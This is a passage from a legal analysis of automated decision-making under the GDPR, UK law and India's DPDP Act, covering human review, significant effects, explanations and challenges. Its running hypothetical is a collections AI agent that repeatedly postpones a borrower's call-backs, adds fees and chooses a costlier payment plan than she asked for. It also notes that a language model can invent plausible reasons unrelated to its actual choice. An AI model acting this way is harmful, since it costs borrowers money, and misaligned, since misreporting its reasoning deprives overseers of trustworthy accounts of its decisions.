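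Uber replied that they were not, because employees on a risk team had examined the software's fraud signals before the accounts were deactivated. The court rejected this "human in the loop" argument and found on the facts that the reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound. The drivers had had no personal contact with Uber's staff about the accusations, and Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. The court added that Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions. Uber did not comply, and in October 2023 the drivers won €584,000 in penalty payments, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

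The Uber ruling is a better guide to what fails as genuine human involvement than to what is enough, although the law firm commentary *Uber judgment*, from BDK Advokati, treats it as a source of specific requirements. The court did not have to decide how much review would have been enough, since Uber had not shown that its reviewers did much at all. The ruling also does not mean that staff must speak to the person in every case. The Dutch authority says only that contact may sometimes be necessary. In a fraud case, though, a reviewer who never hears from the driver may miss an innocent explanation that does not appear in the trip data.

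In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations of drivers between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's system temporarily blocked drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently blocked those whose ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French authority CNIL, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". The deputy chair of the Dutch authority said that a human should have reviewed these decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has appealed.

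The fine gives little guidance on how thorough a review must be, because the authority found that there was no review. The 2023 judgment is more useful for a company that does employ reviewers. It means the company must be able to explain who they are and what they do.

### When the reviewer almost always agrees

The ICO gives an example of meaningful involvement in which an automated clocking-in system flags that an employee has been late a certain number of times. An HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The manager makes the decision and can consider things that the clock doesn't record. In a similar Dutch example, software flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in later than colleagues, and the reviewer sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment.

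At the other extreme, a clerk receives 400 recommendations a day to suspend customers' accounts and confirms every one without opening a file. WP251 still treats a decision as solely automated when a person "routinely applies automatically generated profiles" without any actual influence on the result, as this clerk does.

It is harder to classify a competent reviewer who has the right data and enough time but agrees with the software in 99% of cases. She might be careful and the software very accurate, or she might have stopped paying attention. Her agreement rate fits both explanations. The table shows three hypothetical reviewers who each consider 1,000 recommendations and override ten.

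| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones corrected | Right ones changed by mistake | Agreement rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| B | 100 | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| C | 100 | 0 | 10 | 99% |

Out of 100 mistakes, reviewer A catches all of them, reviewer B misses 90, and reviewer C misses all of them and adds ten more. A regulator who saw only the last column couldn't distinguish between the three reviewers.

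The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats the number of overrides as a "starting point for further investigation". It suggests that organisations insert misleading data or wrong outputs to see whether reviewers notice. They can also ask a reviewer to decide some cases before she sees the software's answer, and then compare the two.

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 genuine recommendations from the software and overrides ten, all correctly. The organisation has also planted 50 errors among her cases. If she finds 45 of them, she is catching about 90% of mistakes, which suggests that the software made about 11 real mistakes and she missed one. If she finds only five, she is catching about 10%, which suggests that the software made about 100 real mistakes and she missed 90. These estimates depend on the planted errors being about as hard to spot as real ones. A reviewer may also be more careful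 than usual if she knows she is being tested.

The agreement rate is more informative when combined with separate evidence of the software's accuracy. If successful appeals later show that 30 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong and the reviewer had overridden none, she probably was not checking them properly. The overall agreement rate can still hide differences between groups of people. Respondents to the Dutch consultation warned that a reviewer may follow the algorithm for one group and rely on her own judgement for another.

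A low agreement rate doesn't prove meaningful involvement either. A company that expects regulators to look at overrides could tell staff to reverse 5% of recommendations, and the staff could choose those cases at random. Some reviewers also distrust software that is more accurate than they are and override it when it is right.

WP251 refers to actual influence on the result, and the ICO to actual impact on the outcome. It makes sense to apply both phrases by asking whether the reviewer considered the case and whether the result would have been different if she had reached a different view. Reviewer A can meet that test in all 1,000 cases, including the 990 in which she agreed with the software. A literal reading might instead exclude anyone who approves the software's recommendation, because the result would have been the same without her. A careful reviewer would then be meaningfully involved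 only when she disagreed, and an organisation with excellent software could hardly ever make a human decision.

Whether human involvement counts has to be judged for each person's case, so records of that case are better evidence than the overall rate at which reviewers agree with the system. For a loan application, the records might show that the reviewer opened the bank statements, spent six minutes on the file and wrote down why she agreed with the refusal.

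## Which effects on a person are significant enough

Even if nobody took a real part in a decision, Article 22 applies only if the decision has a legal effect on someone or affects them to a similar degree. The GDPR defines neither kind of effect. The main guidance is again WP251, the 2017 *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* from the Article 29 Working Party, a former advisory body of Europe's data protection authorities. British law uses the same two effects to define a "significant decision", and the ICO explains them in its draft guidance.

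### Legal effects

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's legal rights, legal status or rights under a contract. The Working Party's examples include cancelling a contract, denying someone housing benefit and refusing them admission to a country. The ICO adds setting a tax liability and issuing "a penalty, fine, or charge". Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a German practitioner's guide, excludes purely indirect effects. Helbing writes that, on the prevailing view, refusing someone a loan has no legal effect because the applicant's legal position stays the same. The refusal therefore counts only if its effect on the applicant is similarly significant.

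A decision can significantly affect a person without having a legal effect. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes a 2020 ruling on SyRI by a court in The Hague. SyRI was a Dutch government system that linked data from many public bodies and reported people who seemed worth investigating for welfare fraud. The court found that submitting such a report had no legal effect on the person but did affect them significantly. It did not decide whether the other conditions of Article 22 were met.

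It is less clear whether a legal effect can be too small to count. A €12 late fee increases what a borrower owes under the contract, so on a literal reading it has a legal effect, and Article 22(1) sets no minimum amount. The ICO's reference to a "charge" seems to support this reading. But the ICO gives a charge as an example of enforcement, alongside benefits, licences and taxes, and may have been thinking of public authorities.

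The literal reading would also cover every automatically calculated phone bill, which is hard to reconcile with the Article 29 Working Party's view that Article 22 covers only "serious impactful effects". The Working Party's draft of October 2017 gave the example of a customer whose phone is cut off because they forgot to pay the bill before a holiday. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2017) called this example trivial, and the final version omits it. Whether a small contractual charge counts is still open to argument. If it does, a borrower could show that a late fee was significant without proving anything about her finances.

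### Effects of similar weight

For effects that are not legal, the Article 29 Working Party gives three indicators. The decision must have the potential to:

- significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices;
- have a prolonged or permanent impact on them; or
- at its most extreme, exclude them or discriminate against them.

Meeting one indicator is enough, but none of them gives a way to measure how significant an effect is. The indicator "significantly affect" uses the word it is supposed to explain. A permanent effect can be trivial, as when a shop's software permanently removes someone from its birthday mailing list. The indicators are more useful as questions to ask about a decision that might be as serious for someone as losing a legal right.

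*Is That Your Final Decision?* left open whether an effect must actually occur. The Working Party's use of the word "potential" suggests that it need not. This suits an organisation that has to plan its safeguards before it knows how its decisions will turn out. Someone who makes a claim afterwards may have to show more, because when a man wanted his credit score explained, Austria's supreme administrative court required a decision that had seriously affected him.

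The threshold seems to have risen between the draft and final versions of the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines. The draft required effects to be "more than trivial" and important enough to deserve attention. It gave three examples of credit decisions that would all fall under Article 22: hiring a city bike for two hours on holiday, buying a television or kitchen appliance on credit, and getting a mortgage for a first home. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership objected that "more than trivial" was potentially a very low bar and that being unable to hire a bike for two hours did not seem to meet the right threshold. The final version drops the phrase and the three examples, and adds the indicator about prolonged or permanent impact.

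The bike example is not completely settled. Recital 71 lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a typical significant decision and sets no minimum amount of credit. But a two-hour inconvenience on holiday is hard to compare with the loss of a legal right.

### The ICO's list and examples

The ICO describes a similarly significant effect as one with an equivalent impact on someone's "circumstances, behaviour, opportunities, or choices". If an organisation is unsure whether a decision qualifies, it should consider how far the decision affects the person's:

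- finances, including credit, bank accounts, insurance and benefits;
- work, including recruitment and promotion;
- health, including access to treatment;
- education, including grades;
- housing;
- access to essential public and private services;
- reputation, for example through scores that affect professional standing;
- behaviour;
- choices, for example through dynamic pricing or discriminatory offers.

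Almost any decision about a customer affects something on this list, so the size of the effect matters too. The ICO's contrasting examples give some idea of how large it must be.

One example is a video service that recommends content based on what a person has watched before. Nobody at the company is involved, and the recommendation may influence what the person watches next. The ICO says this typically isn't a significant effect. The viewer can ignore the recommendation without losing anything.

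In another example, an automated decision freezes someone's bank account because of possible fraud. The ICO says this can be significant because it affects the person's finances and may have knock-on effects. The customer might miss a rent payment, for instance. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership argued in 2017 that a single card block to prevent fraud is merely an inconvenience. Both views can be right, because a customer whose card fails in a restaurant may be able to pay with another one, while a customer whose only account stays frozen for a week can't pay for anything. The ICO does not say how long a freeze must last to be significant, and a day might be enough for someone with no savings.

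The ICO's third example is an online game that profiles children while they play and offers them personalised advantages to keep them playing. The ICO considers this likely to be significant because it manipulates the children's choices and behaviour, for example by making them feel that they will miss out if they play less. In principle a child can refuse these offers, just as a viewer can ignore a recommended film. But the players are children, and the company designed the system to extend their playing time instead of letting them make an active choice. (No single reward is likely to have much effect, so the ICO appears to be looking at the system as a whole.)

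Recommendations aimed at young people can also be significant. The ICO mentions recommendations that encourage unhealthy eating among teenagers whom profiling has identified as more susceptible. Article 22 does not distinguish children from adults, but the Article 29 Working Party says that an automated decision that influences a child's choices and behaviour could have a significant effect, depending on the choices and behaviour involved. It also warns about games that use profiling to target the players most likely to spend money.

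### The same decision for different people

Age is only one reason why the same decision can be trivial for one person and serious for another. The Article 29 Working Party gives the example of advertisements for high-interest loans. Most people can ignore them, but someone in financial difficulties who sees them regularly may sign up and get further into debt. The final guidelines describe this person as "known or likely to be" in difficulty, wording added to the draft after the Centre for Information Policy Leadership complained that advertisers usually cannot know who is vulnerable.

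The centre wanted organisations to judge significance by the effect on an average person, unless they had information that allowed a more individual assessment. It accepted that being unable to hire a bike might seriously affect a particular customer. But finding this out would take a lot of investigation and might require the company to collect more personal data, which would conflict with the GDPR's principle of collecting no more than necessary.

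The ICO instead advises organisations that make decisions on a large scale to apply the legal safeguards to all of them, unless they are confident that they can accurately identify the people who will be seriously affected. An organisation that applies the safeguards to every decision doesn't have to investigate anyone's circumstances.

Suppose a lender's software charges 10,000 customers a late fee in one month, and the fee causes serious hardship for 300 of them. If the lender considers only the average customer, the 300 get no safeguards. Under the ICO's approach, all 10,000 get safeguards unless the lender can reliably identify the 300. This may take less work than it seems, because some safeguards, such as human review on request, take up staff time only when someone uses them. If 2% of the customers ask for a review, staff review 200 cases.

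A model that picks out vulnerable customers might not be accurate enough. If it found 270 of the 300, the other 30 would still have no safeguards, and they might be the customers who had told the lender least about their problems.

A lender that uses a collections agent may struggle to argue that it knows nothing about its borrowers' circumstances, because the agent has their payment histories and reads their messages. If a borrower writes that she has lost her job and can't pay for heating, the lender has information that would justify an individual assessment even under the centre's approach.

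The ICO's solution works better in the UK than it would in the EU. In the UK, most solely automated decisions are lawful with safeguards, so treating too many people as significantly affected mainly creates extra work. An EU lender that treated all 10,000 fees as significant would need an Article 22 exception to justify each one.

*Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), an article on the limits of the GDPR's rights, also raises the question of whether a decision must be significant for an individual or for society. A pattern of advertisements may harm a whole group even if each advertisement matters little to the person who sees it. Article 22 refers to a decision that affects "him or her", so harm to the group does not obviously help any one member meet the test.

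### A small fee, a short delay and a worse price

The collections agent's acts show how much depends on the borrower's situation, even when each act is considered alone.

A €12 late fee makes little difference to a borrower with €8,000 in the bank. It could plausibly be significant for an insolvent borrower who has €15 to last until payday, because she would have €3 left and might have to go without food. But the fee may not change an insolvent borrower's life at all if the lender adds it to a €40,000 debt that she will never be able to repay, and takes nothing from her account. Thomas Helbing says that debt collection measures do not, as a rule, have a significant effect. This is a sensible starting point for most late fees, but it allows for exceptions such as the borrower with €15.

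A one-day delay usually matters even less. If the agent moves a call-back from Tuesday to Wednesday, most borrowers just wait another day. But a borrower who has to apply for a payment pause by midnight on Tuesday, and can only do so by phone, loses the pause and may then default on the loan. The Article 29 Working Party's indicator concerns how long the impact lasts, which in her case may be years. The agent's records might show only that it rescheduled a call.

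Lawyers have argued more about prices. The Working Party says that personalised pricing could be significant, for instance when "prohibitively high" prices keep a person from buying something at all. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership asked how anyone could define "prohibitively high" when everyone's finances are different. In the IAPP's *Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision making?*, a trade-press article on the 2017 draft, the privacy lawyer Ustaran predicted that the rule would effectively prohibit differential pricing. That reading seems too broad, because the guidelines' only example is a price that excludes people. Helbing considers minor price differences below the threshold. If one driver pays €500 for car insurance and another pays €515, the difference is unlikely to count. A quote of €2,000 would be a much stronger case because it might force the second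 driver to give up the car, but it is unclear how a regulator would treat a quote of €650.

The ICO may set a lower threshold, since it lists dynamic pricing as something that can affect people's choices and does not mention exclusion. It still expects the effect to be equivalent to a legal one.

The collections agent's overpriced payment plan is probably the act most likely to be significant on its own. It costs far more than a late fee, the borrower is already behind with her payments, and it changes what she has to pay under her contract. Helbing says that Article 22 covers only adverse decisions and does not apply when a system grants a request in full. The lender might therefore argue that offering her a plan was a favour and falls outside the article, but if she asked for the cheapest plan and received a more expensive one, the system did not grant her request in full. In the UK, even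 a favourable decision may count, because the ICO's list of legal effects includes approving access to a benefit as well as refusing it.

### Whether the law should set a number

Neither the Article 29 Working Party nor the ICO sets a minimum sum of money or length of time, and the Working Party admits that it is difficult to be precise. Jisc (2017), which provides digital services to British universities, warned that uncertainty about which decisions Article 22 covers would deter beneficial uses of new technology.

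A fixed threshold would make the law more predictable. If any charge above €100 counted as significant, a lender could program its agent to stop and refer larger charges to an employee. Customers would also know when they had rights, and the lender would not need to find out which of them were poor.

More examples are a weaker substitute, because people disagree about them too. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership drew up its own table of decisions that should and should not count, and placed decisions about energy tariffs among those that could have significant effects. But it said that automatically disconnecting a service when a customer fails to pay on time does not typically have such an effect. If disconnection ends the contract, this conflicts with the Working Party's view that cancelling a contract has a legal effect.

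The main argument against a fixed sum is that it would treat the borrower with €8,000 and the borrower with €15 the same. A percentage of income would be somewhat fairer. A €12 fee is 0.3% of a monthly income of €4,000 and 1.5% of an income of €800. But the lender would need to know every borrower's income, and the percentage would still ignore savings and rent. A damaged reputation or a missed deadline also has no obvious monetary value. A company could also avoid a €100 limit by charging €99, or by splitting a €150 charge in two.

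A presumption might work better than a strict limit. Charges above €100 would always count, and smaller ones would count if they had a serious effect on the particular person. Organisations would be certain about large charges, and the borrower with €15 could still argue that hers affected her seriously. But someone would still have to assess the smaller charges individually, and most of what a collections agent does involves small charges or none.

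## What the law requires when no human decides

A significant decision made without meaningful human involvement can still be lawful. The EU requires it to fall under an exception to Article 22, while the UK usually requires only safeguards. In both places, much of the protection depends on the person affected finding out about the decision and objecting to it.

### The exceptions in Article 22(2)

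Article 22(2) of the GDPR permits a solely automated decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

Most arguments about the contract exception concern the word "necessary". The Article 29 Working Party read it strictly, so an automated decision isn't necessary if the controller could achieve the same goal by an effective and less intrusive method. The Working Party said automated decisions might be necessary, for example, when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and can't draw up a shortlist without software.

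A law that authorises automated decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards, so these can differ between countries. Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) gives the person affected at least the right to obtain human intervention on request, state their view and contest the decision.

Article 22(4) further restricts automated decisions based on special category data, which include information about health, ethnic origin, religion and political opinions. A controller can make these decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and must have suitable safeguards in either case.

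The collections agent's overpriced payment plan is probably significant on its own, so an EU lender would need an exception for it. Arranging repayment is part of performing a loan contract, but a plan that costs €20 a month too much does not seem necessary for that. Consent is not much stronger as an exception, because the GDPR requires it to be specific and informed, and when the borrower signed the loan agreement, nobody knew what the agent would later do. She could not have learned from a clause about "automated account management" that software might choose an expensive plan for her.

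### The UK's change in February 2026

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles have applied since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The ICO describes the result as "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy).

A British lender can now refuse a loan automatically without relying on one of the three exceptions. It still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the applicant's data, such as its legitimate interests. It can't rely on a "recognised legitimate interest", a public-interest purpose that the legislation approves in advance.

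Article 22B keeps a general prohibition on decisions that involve special category data. According to Inside Privacy, such a decision is allowed if the person gives explicit consent, or if the controller can show both a substantial public interest and that the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

This restriction could easily apply to an agent that reads people's messages. Suppose a borrower writes that she missed two payments because she was in hospital. If the agent takes this into account when it chooses her payment plan, the decision involves health data and the lender needs one of the two justifications. The lender could program the agent to ignore anything about health, but the agent would then treat her like someone who had not bothered to pay. It would be safer to have an employee decide her case.

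For other decisions, the main duties are in Article 22C. The controller must give people information about the decisions made about them, and must let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), says that a general description in a privacy notice is not enough. A refused loan applicant might need to know which data the lender used, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. When the lender announces the decision, it should also explain how to challenge it.

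Article 22(3) of the EU's GDPR does not list this kind of information among its safeguards. An EU controller must tell people in advance that it makes automated decisions and broadly how they work, but people usually have to ask for an explanation of their own case. If the ICO keeps its draft, refused applicants will get more information without asking under British law than under EU law, even though British law is more permissive.

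Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful, which decisions have a similarly significant effect, and what further safeguards controllers must provide. Ministers could therefore settle some of the questions that the ICO can only give guidance on.

### The Digital Omnibus proposal

The European Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 would have reworded Article 22 as a conditional permission, allowing controllers to make solely automated decisions only in the same three situations. It also added that the contract exception applies even if the controller could have reached the decision by other means.

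Rewording the article from a prohibition with three exceptions to a permission limited to those three situations would not by itself make any more decisions lawful. The new wording could still affect how courts read the article, because they tend to interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. In a position paper, EDRi (2026) objected to the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

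The addition to the contract exception would have made more difference. In recital 38, the Commission explains that a controller would not have to show that "the decision could be taken only by solely automated processing". If several automated methods worked equally well, the controller would have to use the least intrusive one. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the recital with the member states' edits.

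The argument for this change is legal certainty. Given enough time, a human could make almost any decision about a loan or a phone contract. If that alone ruled out the exception, hardly any company could rely on it, and the legislature presumably meant the exception to have some use.

The argument against the change is that the word "necessary" would then restrict very little. A lender always has to make some decision about a loan application. If only the decision has to be necessary, and not its automation, the exception would cover nearly every automatic refusal. EDRi said in an earlier paper (2026) that the change would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. The applicant would still have the rights in Article 22(3), so EU law would move towards the British model, which permits automated decisions and lets people challenge them.

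The member states were not persuaded to restructure the article. An April 2026 note to their representatives, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), described a compromise that kept "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions" and moved the Commission's point about contracts into recital 38. A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so a court could still read "necessary" fairly strictly.

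Supporters of the reform dislike this technique. Barczentewicz (2026) complained in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Council was cutting the operative text and expanding the recitals, which gives more interpretive power to the regulators whose strict readings had prompted the reform. He was writing about the whole package, but his description fits the treatment of Article 22. Companies would get a sentence in their favour but wouldn't know how much weight a regulator would give it.

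The proposal was still not law in early December 2026. The member states agreed their position in October, but negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has adopted its own, according to the Council of the EU. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that members of Parliament had tabled more than 1,000 amendments and that the Council's text gave no date for a vote. Parliament's two lead committees published a joint draft in June. It largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

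### What explanation a person can demand

The leading ruling on explanations arose after a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post on the case. An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least had not properly explained why it couldn't. Another court, which had to enforce that judgment, asked the CJEU what the company had to disclose.

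In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm does not meet this standard, because most people can't interpret one. It may help to tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result. For example, a credit agency might say that CK would have passed if she had lived at the same address for three years instead of one.

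The Court also addressed trade secrets, which SCHUFA had cited to withhold the factors behind OQ's score. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. The authority or court can examine the material in private. Member states can't set the balance in advance by law, so an Austrian provision that generally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. datenschutz-notizen identifies the provision as section 4(6) of Austria's data protection act.

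This stops companies from deciding alone what they can keep secret, but the process can take longer than most people would spend disputing a €12 late fee. The Vienna court referred its case to the CJEU on 11 February 2022, and that stage alone took three years.

### Notice of an agent's acts

These remedies work best when a person receives a refusal, asks why and challenges it. But the borrower in the collections case receives many small communications and hears nothing about some acts.

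| Act | How the borrower might learn of it | What a successful challenge could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Late fee | Her account statement | A €12 refund |
| Postponed call-back | The phone doesn't ring | A call now, but not the time she lost |
| Message | She receives it | Fewer messages in future |
| Payment plan | An offer that may not mention cheaper plans | A cheaper plan and a refund of the difference |

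The ICO's draft requires information about "all ADM", but it uses that term only for solely automated decisions with significant effects. If only the payment plan meets this definition, the lender has to explain nothing else under Article 22C. The borrower may see the fees on her statement, but no one has to tell her why the agent postponed nine calls.

Requiring a notice for every act would not help much. She would get 60 notices in six months, 35 of them about messages she had already received. A monthly summary would be more useful. It could list the fees so far, the calls the agent postponed and the difference between her plan and the cheapest one available. However, neither Article 22 nor Article 22C mentions a running total.

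An EU borrower can also ask for her data without knowing about any particular act. The GDPR's right of access covers personal data whether or not there was an automated decision, so she could request the records of her fees, calls and messages. Turki (2026), on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page, notes that Uber drivers used such requests to defend their rights as workers.

The Digital Omnibus could make this harder. The Commission proposed letting controllers refuse or charge for requests when people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might allege such abuse when a borrower wants evidence for a refund. The Council's February draft would instead require the controller to demonstrate abusive intent, for example by showing that the person offered to withdraw the request in return for some benefit. According to Turki, a European Trade Union Institute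 study found that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights.

### Explaining a series of acts

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires an explanation of the procedure that the controller "actually applied". A credit agency usually applies the same formula to everyone, but the collections agent may plan differently for each borrower and change its plan after each reply. A general description of the software would therefore leave out much of what happened to a particular borrower. The lender needs a record of what the agent did, what information it had at the time and which options it considered.

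The ICO recommends an audit trail of the key decision points, and says organisations should understand why a system did not choose the alternatives it considered. This would be particularly useful for the payment plan, which might look reasonable until the borrower learned that the agent had also considered one costing €20 a month less. Asking the agent for an explanation afterwards is a poor substitute for this record, because a language model can write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its choice.

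The lender could also test what would have changed the outcome. It might rerun the choice of payment plan 20 times with a missed March payment in the borrower's file and 20 times without it. If the agent picks the expensive plan in 18 of the runs with the missed payment and only 3 of the runs without it, the missed payment evidently mattered. Testing the full six months this way is much harder. If the agent had called the borrower back in the first week, she might have paid on time and never received most of the later messages. The lender can also only guess how she would have replied to different messages.

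Nannini and colleagues conclude that an AI provider's basic task in complying with EU law is to make an exhaustive inventory of what its agent does, which data and systems it uses and whom it affects. A lender without such an inventory would also struggle to answer an access request or explain a disputed payment plan.

### Contesting the outcome

Suppose the borrower challenges a single late fee. An employee confirms that the payment was late and that the contract allows a €12 charge, so she upholds the fee. She could do the same for the other 14 and be right each time. She would notice the problem only if she saw that the borrower was trying to arrange a new payment date and that the agent kept postponing the call.

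For a decision within Article 22C, the ICO says the reviewer should have all the relevant data and original facts that the system used, as well as anything the person affected adds. An agent that bases its next step on earlier ones has used the account's history, so there is a good argument that she should read that history too. She also needs the authority to do more than refund one fee, because the agent may repeat the problem the following week if she can't change the payment plan or stop further postponements.

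Reviews can also be slow. The ICO gives organisations one month to act on a challenge, or three if it is complex or the person makes several requests. A borrower who contests 15 fees separately could therefore give the lender a reason to take longer. Neither Article 22(3) nor Article 22C suspends a decision during the review, so a three-month delay on the payment plan would cost her another €60, although the lender could refund it if she won.

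The lender might have staff review a sample of accounts to find these problems itself. The ICO recommends monitoring how often reviewers change decisions after a challenge, since frequent changes may indicate a fault in the system. But a low number of successful challenges is weak evidence that the system works if borrowers don't know what the agent did. Reviewing a sample also doesn't satisfy the duty to offer human intervention, because the person affected has to be able to start the review.

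If the payment plan is the only significant decision, these rights cover €240 of the borrower's €420 loss. She can still dispute the €180 in late fees under her contract or through an ordinary complaint, but the lender doesn't owe her human intervention under Article 22 or Article 22C for any of them.

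## India: a data protection law without a right to human review

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 regulates automated processing but gives nobody a right against solely automated decisions, so it contains no test of human involvement. Under the official text, India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), people can obtain a summary of their data, correct or erase the data, raise a grievance and nominate someone to act for them after death or incapacity. None of these rights entitles a refused loan applicant to have a person review the application.

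Most of the Act is not yet in force. The government brought the first sections into force on 13 November 2025, the date on the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), and gave organisations 18 months to prepare for the main duties. *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* (Sharma, 2026) gives 13 May 2027 as the date those duties start. According to the government's summary, the Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), the Rules came out on 14 November, so they may start a day later than the Act.

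| Provision | What it covers | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 2(b) and 2(x) | Definitions of "automated" and "processing" | 13 November 2025 |
| Section 8(3) | Accuracy of data used for decisions | May 2027 |
| Sections 8(10) and 13, rule 14(3) | Grievances | May 2027 |
| Section 10, rule 13 | Extra duties for "significant" organisations, including software checks | May 2027 |
| Sections 11 and 12 | Access, correction and erasure | May 2027 |
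| Section 17 | Exemptions | May 2027 |

### What the Act and the Rules require

Section 2(b) defines "automated" as any digital process that can operate automatically "in response to instructions given or otherwise" to process data. The words "or otherwise" let the definition cover an AI agent that devises its own steps as well as a program that follows fixed ones. Section 2(x) defines processing as a "wholly or partly automated operation or set of operations" on digital personal data. Because partly automated processing is included, the Act, unlike Article 22, still applies when a loan officer really weighs an application.

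Section 8(3) is the Act's closest provision to a rule on decisions. If personal data are likely to be "used to make a decision that affects" the person, the data fiduciary (India's term for the controller) must ensure that the data are complete, accurate and consistent. The same duty applies if the data fiduciary is likely to pass the data to another data fiduciary. The section does not require the decision to be solely automated or its effect to be significant, and the Act does not define "decision".

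The duty concerns the data used to make a decision. Suppose a borrower paid on 1 March, but the lender recorded the payment as made on 3 March and its software charged her a late fee. The lender has used inaccurate data. If she did pay on 3 March, the data are accurate, and section 8(3) does not require the fee to be fair.

This duty is harder to apply to predictions. A mark such as "unlikely to cooperate" is data about an identifiable borrower, so it probably has to be accurate too. But a prediction that she has a 70% chance of missing a payment isn't wrong just because she pays. She would have a better argument if the lender had based the prediction on another customer's payments, or on a file that left out half of her own.

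Anyone with a complaint about how an organisation handles their data must first use its grievance system. Rule 14(3) allows up to 90 days for a response. The Press Information Bureau applies the same limit to requests for access and correction, although the rule mentions only grievances. The Act does not require a person to consider the grievance, so a company could apparently let software answer it. Companies must publish contact details for someone who can answer questions about their use of data, but that person does not need the power to change a decision.

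The government can designate organisations as "significant data fiduciaries", based on factors such as the volume and sensitivity of their data. These fiduciaries must appoint a data protection officer and an independent auditor, and carry out an impact assessment and an audit every 12 months. A 2026 order clarified the audit duties, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026).

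Rule 13(3) also requires these organisations to check that their technical measures, "including algorithmic software", are not likely to endanger people's rights. The rule covers software for hosting, displaying, uploading, modifying, publishing, transmitting, storing, updating or sharing personal data. The list does not include scoring people or making decisions about them. A collections agent might still fall under the rule because it updates the borrower's account whenever it adds a fee. It is also unclear which rights the lender has to consider. If the rule refers only to the rights in the Act, an overpriced payment plan endangers none of them. If it includes wider rights, such as equality, the lender would at least have to check whether the agent treats some groups worse than others.

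### How the right came to be absent

In 2017 the government appointed a committee under B. N. Srikrishna, a former Supreme Court judge, to study data protection. It reported in July 2018, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Legislative Brief Digital Personal Data Protection Bill 2023*. The committee recommended against copying the European right to object to automated decisions. It thought the main danger was discrimination, and that organisations should remove this from their systems in advance instead of waiting for individuals to object.

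This is a reasonable argument about discrimination, which a single refused applicant can rarely detect. It is much weaker for mistakes in individual cases. An employer might test its recruitment software on 10,000 applications and find no bias against any group, but the software could still reject one woman because it misread her degree certificate. She is the person most likely to notice the mistake, and a right to human review would give her a way to correct it.

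The bill the government introduced in December 2019 also left out the right, but it gave organisations more duties than the present Act does. It counted the denial of a service after an "evaluative decision" as harm, let people claim compensation for harm, and required significant data fiduciaries to assess large-scale profiling before they began it. A parliamentary committee reported on the bill in December 2021, and the government withdrew it in August 2022. A new draft followed in November 2022, and Parliament passed the Act in August 2023.

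The Act defines neither harm nor profiling, and gives people no right to compensation. In a history of the legislation, Parsheera (2025) criticises its protections as weaker than those in earlier drafts and in other countries, and expects that Parliament or the courts will have to develop the law further. The committee omitted a right to human review of automated decisions because it wanted organisations to prevent harm so that individuals wouldn't have to object. That argument is weaker now that Parliament has dropped some of the duties that would have made organisations do this.

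### Binding rules and recommendations for lenders

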